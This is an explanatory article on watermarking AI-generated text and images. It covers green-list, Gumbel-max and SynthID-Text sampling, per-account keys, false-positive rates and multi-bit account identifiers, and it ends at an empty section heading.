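# Tracing AI outputs to accounts with watermarks: keys, embedded messages and detector access

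## How is a watermark written into AI output and read back?

A watermark is a hidden signal that a provider places in the text, images or audio its models produce, and that a detector can later recover. A secret key held by the provider determines the signal's pattern, and the detector needs the same key to test for it. Marked content looks the same as any other content to a reader without the key. Providers mostly use watermarks to show that content came from one of their models. They could also give each account its own key, or encode an account number in the signal, to trace an output to the account that generated it, even after someone has copied it out of the provider's service. This is usually called attribution.

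Three methods dominate the work on text. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described the earliest in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). Two months later, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presented the green-list method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) then described SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot. All three methods act when software picks the next word, and none requires retraining the model or adding hidden characters to the text.

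### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" might both be likely, and a random number determines which one appears. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer.

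Normally nobody keeps that random number. A watermarking sampler instead gets its numbers from a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic routine that takes in the key and the last few tokens of the text. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the same inputs always produce the same output. Anthropic, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different to play, but someone with a record of the moves and a table of pi could work out afterwards where the moves came from.

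The function takes the preceding tokens as input so that the pattern changes from one position to the next, and because those tokens stay with the text when it is copied elsewhere. At each position, a detector recomputes the pseudorandom values from the key and the preceding tokens, then measures how well the text agrees with them. It doesn't need the prompt or the model, so detection takes little compute.

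The number of preceding tokens to use is a compromise. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used one in their basic version, and Dathathri and colleagues used four. Changing a single word scrambles the values at several later positions if the window is long, but the same contexts recur if it is short, so a patient outsider can tabulate which words tend to follow them.

### Green lists and the z-score

The green-list method is the easiest to follow by hand. At each position, the sampler feeds the previous token into a hash function (with a secret key, if the provider wants to keep the test private) and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the "hard" version, it then draws only from the green list. Each token in unmarked text has about a half chance of being green, so the chance that all T tokens are green is about 1/2^T, which is tiny after a dozen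 tokens. The hard version can also block an obvious word, since the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" falls on the red list.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore proposed a "soft" version, which adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax. With δ = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. The effect is largest when the model is undecided. If only two words are possible and they are equally likely, the green one now appears 88% of the time instead of 50%. If the red word started with a probability of 99.9%, the green one still appears less than 1% of the time, so the text almost always reads as it would have without the watermark.

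Detection is a matter of counting. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number that are green, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. The score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. Take a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green. Chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2, and unmarked text scores that high only about once in 100,000 texts.

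The provider sets a score threshold above which the detector flags a text as watermarked. This threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of content without the key's mark that the detector wrongly flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used z > 4, for a rate of about 3 in 100,000. That rate is nearly negligible for a single suspicious document, but a platform that ran a million unmarked texts through the detector would expect about 30 false alarms. The false positive rate also differs from the probability that a flagged text is unmarked, which depends on how much of the tested material carried the mark.

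The test catches more marked text when δ is larger. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model, OPT-1.3B, continue about 500 news-like passages for roughly 200 tokens each. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. With δ = 1, only 76.7% did. The detector flagged none of the human-written comparison texts in these runs, but 500 texts are far too few to check a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 directly. That rate is calculated from a statistical model that assumes each token is green or not independently of the others, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment. Counting each repeated phrase only once corrects for this.

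### Aaronson's Gumbel-max rule

Adding δ to the green logits changes the model's probabilities, if only a little. Aaronson's method leaves them alone. He gave the rule in a 2023 interview with AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast. For every candidate token i, the pseudorandom function supplies a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model supplies its probability pᵢ. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of

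rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and gets r = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and gets r = 0.8. Then 0.5^(1/0.6) is about 0.32 and 0.8^(1/0.4) is about 0.57, so the model outputs "grey". An unlikely token has a large exponent, so the model can output it only if its r is very close to 1.

This rule preserves the model's probabilities. Maximising r^(1/p) is the same as minimising −ln(r)/p, and if r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. The rule therefore picks whichever of several independent events, with rates p₁, p₂ and so on, happens first. The event with rate pᵢ happens first with probability exactly pᵢ.

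The winning token nevertheless tends to have a high r, and the detector looks for that. It cannot know the probabilities, because it doesn't have the prompt, but it can recompute r for each token that actually appears. The score is the sum over the text of

ln(1/(1 − r)).

In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of scores for unmarked text, a gamma distribution with shape n for n tokens, which a detector can use to calculate its false positive rate. In marked text the average depends on how much choice the model had. The term averages 1.5 where two tokens were equally likely and about 2.9 where ten were, but it stays at 1 where only one token was possible. Two hundred choices between two equally likely tokens would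 therefore score about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows like (1/δ²) × log(1/α). Here δ is the model's average entropy per token, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options, and α is the tolerated error probability. This δ is unrelated to the green-list constant. Lowering α requires relatively few extra tokens, but halving the entropy quadruples the number needed. In OpenAI's prototype, a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

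Under this rule, the key and the context determine each token, so the same prompt under the same key gives the same output. *MirrorMark* (2026), a later watermarking paper, therefore describes the method as deterministic. A user who asks for a second version of a poem gets the first one back unless the provider adds some true randomness or alternates between keys.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

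SynthID-Text keeps some randomness by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. The sampler hashes the key together with the last four tokens to get a seed. From the seed it derives several scoring functions g₁, g₂, …, gₘ, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher g₁ value in each pair advances, with ties broken by a coin toss. The sampler then compares the four remaining candidates in pairs using g₂ and the last two using g₃. The winner becomes the next token.

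The detector recomputes all the g-values for the words it sees and averages them:

Score = (1/mT) × the sum of g_ℓ(x_t) over all m layers and T tokens.

Unmarked text averages 0.5, while marked text scores higher because each word had to win its matches. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, which gives 6,000 values for 200 tokens. At that length, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so a score of 0.526 is four standard deviations above the expected 0.5. Each additional layer adds less evidence than the last, because every layer uses up some of the choice that the model left open. Thirty layers would in principle need 2³⁰ candidates, about a billion, but software can compute each word's probability of winning directly, without playing any matches. On Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

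A layer changes each token's probability by an amount that depends on q, the total probability of the tokens that score 1. It multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q, and the probability of each token that scores 0 by 1 − q. If q is one half, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5, which is a large change. If a token already has a 99% probability, that probability hardly changes, whether the token scores 1 or 0. Averaged over all seeds, the changes cancel out, because two different candidates in a match are equally likely to have the higher score.

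That cancellation works only with two competitors per match. If there are three and two of them are the same word, that word should win two times in three, but it wins only 7 times in 12 because its copies share a single score. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger mark and will accept some loss of quality.

In a live test of the two-competitor version across about 20 million Gemini responses, the thumbs-up rates of the watermarked and unwatermarked models differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

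Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that, instead of taking a plain average, learns from sample texts how to weigh the evidence. Sander and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, used a z-score for their comparisons instead, because the learned detector's accuracy fell sharply on kinds of text it had not been trained on.

### Why some text carries almost no mark

All of these methods need places where the model could reasonably have written something else. Aaronson's example of text without such places is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where the model can choose at most the spacing. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, after which "Mathematica" is the only right word. Computer code is often just as exact, though its comments leave some freedom. If a person asks a model to correct only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words remain the person's own,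 and the corrections may be too few for a watermark to be detected. A translation by the model can carry a full watermark because the model picks every word.

The example failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues show fit this account. A hockey report full of templated dates and times scored z = 2.4 despite the watermark. A near-copy of a human-written sports article, which the model had evidently memorised, scored −1.1. The problem may well grow as models improve, since Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger models, and that training on human feedback can make it more predictable still.

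Detection also depends on length. In the worked example 65% of the tokens were green. Over 50 tokens the same share gives z ≈ 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts reaches by chance. Even under the hard rule, with every token green, a text needs 16 tokens to reach z = 4. A short factual answer is therefore hard to test both because it is short and because it is factual, and a negative result is very weak evidence about where it came from.

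### Changing, preserving and hiding

Researchers sort these methods by whether they change the model's output distribution, meaning the probability of each possible text. *Distortionary* methods change it, as do green lists with a fixed δ and SynthID-Text with more than two competitors per match. Averaged over all possible keys, the distribution stays the same under *non-distortionary*, or distribution-preserving, methods. These include Gumbel-max, two-competitor SynthID-Text and, as Milis and colleagues note, the systems in production.

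The guarantee holds only on average over all possible keys, and in its weakest form it covers a single token. It can fail over a whole response, because the same four-word context may recur and receive the same nudge every time. SynthID-Text switches the watermark off whenever a context repeats within a response, which extends the guarantee to one complete response. The version that Dathathri and colleagues tested still loses some variety across many responses.

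Someone who can query a model often enough can detect its watermark, even if the watermark leaves the quality of each answer intact. A provider may use one key for a long time, and under one key the watermark always favors the same tokens after a given context. The statistical test in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) looks for this consistency using only ordinary queries. On Gemma 7B with SynthID-Text switched on, the test returned a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs.

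*Undetectable* watermarks have to meet a much stricter standard. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, require that the key holder can detect the mark but nobody else can feasibly tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after sending it many prompts and choosing each based on the earlier answers. They show how to build such a mark from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The existence of these functions is a standard assumption in cryptography.

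### Marking an image

An image generator can hide a watermark in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from and cleans up step by step until a picture appears. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach. It takes the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves, and writes a pattern of concentric rings near the centre. The values along the rings are the key. The model then generates the picture as usual, and the mark shows up only as small differences in layout that a viewer cannot tell from ordinary variation. To test a picture, the provider runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, transforms it again, and measures how far the values in the ring area are from the key. A small distance indicates a match, and a statistical test converts the distance into a p-value. The pattern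 keeps its ring shape when someone rotates the picture, which helps the mark survive. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that Tree-Ring has trouble telling different keys apart, so it can support only a small number of them, which limits its use for attribution.

### What a mark can carry, and what isn't a watermark

In their basic form, all the schemes above are zero-bit watermarks: the detector tests for one key and shows only whether its mark is present. Anthropic, for example, states that the mark in Claude's text does not identify a user, organisation or chat. A multi-bit watermark also carries a readable message, such as an account number. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) extends the SynthID-Text tournament to carry multi-bit messages, and *MirrorMark* is another multi-bit design. A zero-bit scheme can still distinguish accounts if each has its own key, because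 the provider can try the keys one after another.

Signed metadata can also record where a file came from. Under C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers and photo editors also use, the software that makes a file attaches a cryptographically signed note about its origin. Any compatible program can read the note and check that nobody has altered it. The note is stored separately from the picture and leaves it unchanged, but this also makes the note easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and a paragraph pasted into an email has no metadata to begin with.

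Classifiers such as Pangram work without a key. They estimate whether a machine wrote a text from its word choice and sentence patterns, so they can be tried on text that has no watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list their drawbacks: classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and depend on a gap between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve. Text without a watermark also contains no secret held by the provider that a classifier could use to tell two customers of the same model apart.

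## How does giving each account its own key identify the source?

A detector can find a zero-bit watermark only with the right key. If every account has a different key, the key that detects the watermark shows which account generated the text, even though the watermark contains no name or number. Suppose a provider has three customers, A, B and C, and uses the green-list method with a separate key for each. To trace a 200-token text found on a forum, the provider counts its green tokens with each key and gets 98, 130 and 104, which give z-scores of −0.3, 4.2 and 0.6. Only B's score is too high to be explained by chance. The green lists of A and C were not used to generate the text, so it scores like unmarked text under their keys.

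*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) describes this scheme in general terms. An entity is the account, organisation or deployment to which the provider ties a key. The tie is called a key binding, and the provider's record of all the bindings is the key mapping. An internal observer is anyone who can use the detectors and holds the key mapping, such as the provider or an authority to which the provider has given access.

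The provider can compute each account's key from a master secret and the account number with a hash function, so it doesn't have to store millions of keys. *Waterfall* (2024), a framework for watermarking text, similarly derives its patterns from a hash of an ID, so even nearly identical IDs produce unrelated patterns.

### From scores to a name

To attribute an output x, the internal observer runs the detector with every entity's key and picks the entity with the highest score:

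ê(x) = arg maxₑ D(x, kₑ),

where kₑ is the key of entity e and D(x, kₑ) is the score of x under that key. The observer then checks whether the winning score passes the threshold for that key. If it does, the observer attributes the output to that entity. If it doesn't, the observer abstains and names nobody.

The second step is necessary because some key always scores highest, even for a letter that a person wrote by hand. Without a threshold, the rule would attribute that letter to the customer with the highest-scoring key.

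### A test with 16 entities

Aremu and colleagues tested the rule on twelve zero-bit watermarks. Nine were for text generated with the open model Qwen2.5-14B, and three were for images from Stable Diffusion v2.1. They simulated up to 16 entities, each with its own key, and tested 100 outputs per entity. All the entities used the same pool of prompts, so differences in subject matter could not reveal the source. With 16 entities, every method attributed at least 96% of the outputs correctly, whereas random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The lowest rates came from Tree-Ring and from Unigram, a variant of the green-list method that keeps the same green list at every position.

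An output counted as a success only if the correct key scored highest and passed its threshold. The reported rate does not distinguish between naming the wrong entity and naming nobody, although these two failures have very different consequences for the account holders.

Aremu and colleagues set each key's threshold to allow a 1% false positive rate, using outputs generated under the other keys in place of unmarked content. Every output in the test carried one of the 16 marks, so the experiment does not measure how often the rule would attribute human-written text to an account.

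The Tree-Ring result is also limited because its 16 "keys" differed in the radius of the pattern, the shape of the marked area and the noise channel that held it, as well as in the pattern itself. These differences are easier to detect than a change in the secret values alone, and a provider would have far fewer distinct settings than customers.

### Why 1% per key is not 1% overall

Every additional key gives an unmarked text another chance to match by accident. Let p be the false positive rate for one key and N the number of keys. If the results for different keys are independent, the text avoids all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

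1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 16 keys at 1% each, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one key is about 15%. With 1,000 keys it is almost 100%, since an unmarked text would match ten of them on average. When Np is small, the formula gives roughly Np, and the true chance cannot exceed Np even if the results are not independent.

A provider can use the formula in reverse, choosing an acceptable overall rate and calculating the rate to allow per key. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which describes an image watermark for tracing leaked copies of a model, sets its threshold this way. With a million keys, an overall rate of 1% allows about one in 100 million for each key.

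The forum text shows why this correction is needed. Its score of 4.2 was convincing with three customers, because unmarked text scores that high only about once in 100,000 tries. With a million customers, around ten other keys would score at least that high by chance, and B's key would probably not have the highest score.

Even a low overall false-positive rate may be too high for mass screening. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 0.1% carry a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones.

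### How much more text this takes

A stricter threshold requires more evidence, which means longer texts. Suppose again that 65% of the tokens in a marked text are green, where chance would give 50%. The average z-score after T tokens is then

(0.65T − 0.5T) / √(0.25T) = 0.3√T.

With a single key and a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is 2.33, which the average score reaches at about 60 tokens. A false positive rate of one in 100 million raises the threshold to 5.61, which the average score reaches at about 350 tokens. The following table gives the same calculation for other numbers of keys, with the overall false positive rate kept at 1%.

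| Keys | False positive rate per key | Threshold (z) | Tokens for the average score to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 60 |
| 16 | 1 in 1,600 | 3.23 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 350 |
| 180 million | 1 in 18 billion | 6.45 | 460 |

Beyond the first few rows, each tenfold increase in the number of keys requires only about 50 more tokens of text, because the probability of a given share of green tokens arising by chance falls exponentially with length.

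These lengths are somewhat optimistic, because about half of marked texts score below the average. For 95% of them to pass, they would need to be about 170 tokens long with one key and about 570 with a million. A weaker mark would increase the lengths even more. If only 57.5% of the tokens were green, the excess over chance would be half as large and every length in the table would quadruple, to about 1,400 tokens for a million keys. A long essay might still be long enough, but a product review or a social media post would not.

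### How much more computation

The computation grows in direct proportion to the number of keys, unlike the required text length. Testing a 350-token text against a million keys means computing 350 million pseudorandom values. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) cites a report that ChatGPT had more than 180 million monthly users. Testing a 460-token text against 180 million keys means computing about 83 billion values. A provider might accept that for one serious investigation, but not for every document that a school or a platform wanted to check. The paper rejects separate keys because of this computation and proposes embedding a message instead, which makes the search far shorter.

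Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed for the full search. At each position in the text, they generate one long list of pseudorandom numbers from a single secret. User number m gets the same list rotated by m places. If the next token is number x in the vocabulary, user m's value for it is entry m + x of the original list. The detector can therefore rotate the list by x to get every user's value for that token at once, then add up the rotated lists over the whole text to get each user's total. The list needs at least as many entries as there are users, so the computation still grows with the number of users, but each extra user adds very little.

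Checking many keys is easier with images. Tree-Ring's slow step is running the diffusion process backwards, which doesn't depend on the key, so the provider can do it once per image and then compare the recovered noise with each key's pattern.

A provider can also reduce the number of candidates before it starts testing. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) suggests leaving out users whom the provider has verified as trustworthy, or using other security information to pick out likely suspects. Cutting a million accounts to a thousand would reduce the required length in the table from 350 tokens to 200. This calculation holds only if the provider chooses the candidates without looking at their scores.

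### Whether the calculated rates hold

The table assumes that a detector's real false positive rate equals the calculated one, even at one in 100 million. Fernandez and colleagues checked this at higher rates by testing 100,000 Wikipedia texts against ten keys each. With the usual z-test, false positives were much more common than calculated. One unmarked text, an encyclopedia entry full of repeated formatting, had a calculated p-value of 10⁻²¹, low enough to pass every threshold in the table. Fernandez and colleagues then replaced the normal approximation with exact formulas and counted each combination of context and token only once. The observed rates then matched the calculated ones for nearly all settings, but these million tests are too few to confirm a rate of one in 100 million.

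The false-positive rate also varies from key to key. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random keys for each of several watermarks on collections of unmarked text, with the detection threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Averaged over the keys, the rate was at or below 1%. But on the collection where the green-list method did worst, 14.7% of its keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the texts. Some keys put common word pairs on the green list, such as "the" after a frequent preposition, and so consistently give ordinary prose a higher score. Methods that use the last four tokens as context have fewer such keys, because the same four tokens seldom recur in sequence except in repetitive text such as computer code.

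Some keys produce more false matches than others, so a provider with one key depends on luck in choosing it. If every account has its own key, the total number of false matches stays close to the number expected from the average rate, but they fall disproportionately on the customers whose keys produce more of them. Those customers would face a higher risk of false accusation for as long as the keys stayed assigned to them.

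One remedy is to calibrate each key separately by running its detector on unmarked texts and setting the threshold from the scores. This works for a 1% false-positive rate, but Dao and colleagues point out that n calibration texts cannot give a p-value below 1/(n + 1). To reach one in 100 million, a provider would need to score about 100 million texts under each of its million keys. Calibration can also fail on text unlike the calibration texts. When Dao and colleagues calibrated SynthID-Text's learned detector on web pages for a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code.

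They recommend a stricter threshold instead. If the average rate over all possible keys is at most one in 10 billion, then at most 1% of keys can have a rate above one in 100 million, since a larger share would pull the average up. In the green-list example, a threshold of one in 10 billion requires about 450 tokens instead of 350. This method needs no calibration texts, but the detector's average rate must follow from theory, and the rate of SynthID-Text's learned detector does not.

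### Tests with more than 16 keys

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each of whom generated 100 texts with the small open model Guanaco-7B. They added identifiers with no texts to extend the results to up to 100,000 candidates. The texts averaged 149 tokens, and some had only four. At an overall false positive rate of one in a million, the green-list method identified the source of 69% of the texts when there were 10 candidates and 55% when there were 10,000. For Aaronson's Gumbel-max method, the share fell from 61% to 46%. With 100,000 candidates and the same false positive rate, they report a success rate of about 50%.

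These figures are well below the 96% in the 16-entity test, mainly because the threshold was much stricter. At an overall rate of one in a thousand, the green-list method still identified 68% of the texts among 10,000 candidates. The failures were texts that scored too low for the detector to flag, and it never picked the wrong user for a marked text it had flagged.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, ran a similar experiment without holding the false positive rate fixed. They chose thresholds on a set of development texts and then measured both kinds of error. As the number of keys rose from 20 to 2,000, the false positive rate rose from 17.8% to 29.5%, and the share of texts that the detector classified entirely correctly fell from 82.4% to 72.1%. Some of the errors added by the extra keys were therefore false alarms, whereas in Fernandez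 and colleagues' experiment they were missed texts.

Fu and Russell's solution is to put two watermarks in each text. A hash of the preceding tokens determines whether the next token carries a mark common to all users or the individual user's mark. The detector looks for the common mark and also requires a high score under one of the user keys. Checking for the common mark takes a single test, however many users there are. The false positive rate showed no upward trend as the number of keys grew, and it was 9.5% with 2,000 keys. A provider could also save computation by searching through the users' keys only after finding the common mark. But fewer tokens now carry each user's own mark, and the share of texts classified entirely correctly was lower than before, at 68.9% with 2,000 keys.

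For images, Wen and colleagues left open whether Tree-Ring could give every user a unique key. Ci, Yang and colleagues, in *RingID*, found that it could not. They matched each unedited image to the closest key, and this identified the right one 79% of the time with 32 keys, 45% with 128 and 20% with 2,048. Tree-Ring is much better at separating marked images from unmarked ones, partly because it discards part of the result when it writes the rings into the noise, which has the side effect of bringing every marked image closer to the reference pattern. This helps detect a mark, but it affects all keys equally and so doesn't help tell them apart.

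Ci and colleagues' redesigned version, RingID, gives each ring one of two widely separated values, so 11 rings provide 2¹¹ = 2,048 distinct keys. It also adds a second pattern in another channel of the noise. With 2,048 keys, it identified every unedited image in the test, but only 8% of images after cropping and rescaling. In tests with up to 32,768 keys, average accuracy across various edits fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of keys was multiplied by the same factor.

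The largest tests of attribution use messages instead of separate keys. Jiang and colleagues gave each simulated user a string of 64 bits and embedded it in small images. Their detector attributes an image to the user with the closest string if at least 58 bits match. A random string matches a given user's that closely only about once in 220 billion tries, so false matches should be rare even with many users. With a million users, attribution was still correct for nearly all unedited images. For 100 million users, they give only a calculation.

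No published experiment has given separate keys to a million accounts, let alone to the hundreds of millions on a large service. For text, Fernandez and colleagues appear to have run the largest test, with 100,000 candidates, 99% of whom had generated nothing.

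## How can an account identifier be written into the output as a message?

A provider can use the same secret key for every account and write an account number into the text as a string of bits, which avoids searching through millions of keys. A string of b bits has 2^b possible values. That is about 134 million for 27 bits and 268 million for 28, so a service with 180 million users needs 28. Instead of recording which key belongs to which account, the provider records which number does.

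The hard part is fitting the identifier's bits into a text of ordinary length and reading them all back correctly, because a single wrong bit gives a different account number.

### One bit at a time

The green-list method is easy to adapt to carry an account identifier. At each position, the sampler splits the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and adds δ to the logits of the half that matches the bit it is writing. A detector with the key recreates the split and checks which half each token came from. The model sometimes picks a token from the wrong half, so the sampler writes each bit several times. The sampler hashes the previous token to decide which bit of the identifier the next token will carry, and the detector takes a majority vote among the tokens for each bit.

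Suppose the message has 28 bits and the text has 200 tokens, or about seven tokens per bit. If 65% of the tokens come from the intended half, a majority vote of seven tokens gives the right bit 80% of the time. The chance that all 28 bits are right is 0.8²⁸, or about one in 500. Even if each bit were right 99% of the time, about a quarter of the account numbers would be wrong. Researchers therefore report the match rate, the share of texts from which the detector recovers the whole message.

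*HiMark* (2026) notes that there is less evidence for each bit when the message is longer or the text is shorter. One way to avoid this is to feed the whole message into the hash function that picks the green list. Every token is then evidence about the whole message, but the detector has to try all 2^b messages to find the right one, which is as slow as trying one key per account. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* that one such method takes about eight hours to read a 32-bit message.

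Ordinary language also spreads the tokens unevenly over the bits. The word "the" makes up 3.4% of the tokens in a large collection of web text. With 32 bits, an even split would give each bit 3.1% of the tokens, so "the" alone exceeds the even share of whichever bit it points to. Other words point to that bit too, and some of the remaining bits get very few tokens or none, so the detector can only guess their values.

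### Segments and error correction

Qu and colleagues group the message's bits into segments. A hash of the previous token selects a segment, and a hash of that token and the segment's value determines the green list. In their example, the message 01100011 forms four segments with the values 1, 2, 0 and 3. After "Matt sat on the", the hash of "the" selects the segment with value 2, and the hash of "the" and 2 puts "floor" and "couch" on the green list. The model gave "chair" a logit of 2.2 and "couch" a logit of 1.7. Adding δ = 2 raises "couch" to 3.7, so the sampler picks it.

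To read the message, the detector tries every possible value of each segment and keeps the one with the most green tokens. For a 28-bit message in four segments of seven bits, this takes 4 × 2⁷ = 512 trials instead of 268 million. Using segments also distributes the tokens more evenly. In a 16-bit example with 200 tokens, each four-bit segment received between 48 and 56 tokens, whereas single bits received between 3 and 23.

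Some segments will still be misread, especially after someone has edited the text. Qu and colleagues therefore add a Reed-Solomon code, which is an error-correcting code. It expands k segments into n, and a decoder can recover the original k if at most (n − k)/2 of the n are wrong. Expanding four segments into eight, for example, lets the decoder correct two wrong ones. The code corrects whole segments, which suits this method because a misread segment often has several wrong bits. The disadvantage is that more segments have to share the same tokens.

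Qu and colleagues' method had a match rate of 97.6% with 20-bit messages, enough for about a million accounts, in texts of 200 tokens. An earlier method by Yoo and colleagues, which assigns each token a short piece of the message, reached 49.2%. Qu and colleagues also proved that their message survives an average of 17 inserted, deleted or replaced tokens per paragraph in this setting, or about one token in twelve. After a copy-paste attack, which mixes marked passages with other text, their match rate was 90%, compared with 32% for the earlier method. Their method read a 32-bit message in 0.6 seconds.

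### More bits in 200 tokens

Several methods from 2026 embed more bits. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) turn each account number into a longer codeword of 127 or 200 bits and write one bit into each token. The detector reads the bits, errors included, and looks up the nearest codeword in a secret codebook. With 24-bit account numbers and 127-bit codewords, any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the nearest one is correct even if up to 17 bits are wrong. Deleting a word would shift all the later bits, so the recommended version measures distance in a way that allows for insertions and deletions. The match rate for 24 bits in 200 tokens was 99.8%.

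The codebook takes up 256 megabytes for 24-bit numbers and 64 gigabytes for 32-bit ones. Searching the larger codebook was too slow for Janas and colleagues to test. They suggest using 256 tokens instead and writing 16 bits into each half.

Their results also depend on the kind of model. With 127 tokens, the match rate was 100% on the base version of Llama 3.2 3B but 61.6% on the version trained to follow instructions, rising to 90.6% with 200 tokens. Instruction training makes the next word more predictable, so even a strong bias often fails to change it. Chatbots are trained this way, so results from base models probably overstate what a provider would achieve.

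All these methods change the model's token probabilities. Janas and colleagues used δ = 6, which multiplies the odds of a favored token by about 400. Two other recent methods leave the probabilities unchanged when averaged over the keys.

*WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the probabilities at each token in ten successive layers. Different layers can carry different bits, so each token provides evidence about several bits. The detector also considers how clear each vote is, whereas a plain majority vote treats 100 to 99 the same as 100 to 0, even though 100 to 99 is weak evidence. For a 32-bit message in 200 tokens, adding an error-correcting code doubled the number of bits in the text, so the share of individual bits read correctly fell from 96.7% to 90.5%. But the share of messages recovered in full rose from 55.9% to 89.8%, because the code could repair most of the errors.

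*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a common way of sampling from a language model. The candidate tokens lie end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability. The sampler normally picks a random point on the line and outputs the token there. PURA instead computes the point from the key and the preceding tokens, then shifts it by an amount that encodes up to three bits, wrapping around at the end of the line. A uniformly random point is still uniformly random after a shift, so every token keeps its probability.

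To read the message, the detector has to run a language model and compute where each token lay on the line. A smaller model from the same family is enough. Using one, Guo and colleagues recovered 36-bit messages from 91.7% of 200-token texts in about 0.05 seconds per text.

| Method | Message | Possible accounts | Text length | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 20 bits | 1 million | 200 tokens | 97.6% |
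| Janas and colleagues | 24 bits | 17 million | 200 tokens | 99.8% |
| Park and colleagues | 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 200 tokens | 89.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 36 bits | 69 billion | 200 tokens | 91.7% |

These figures come from different models and settings, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even for Qu and colleagues' method alone, results vary widely with the settings. Qu and colleagues reported 94.0% for 32 bits in 200 tokens. In retests, Park and colleagues got 17.1% with a weaker bias of δ = 2, while Guo and colleagues got 81.4% with δ = 3 and a longer message of 36 bits. The stronger bias also reduces text quality. In a translation test by Park and colleagues, δ = 3 lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 25.2 to 16.9. Park and colleagues' own method lowered it to 23.2.

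Messages are much harder to recover from shorter or edited texts. Park and colleagues recovered 32-bit messages from only 48% of 100-token texts. When they replaced 10% of the words in 200-token texts with synonyms, the share of messages recovered fell to 32% for 32-bit messages, but only to 86% for 16-bit messages. Translating the texts into French and back left 37% of the 16-bit messages readable.

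### When there is no message to read

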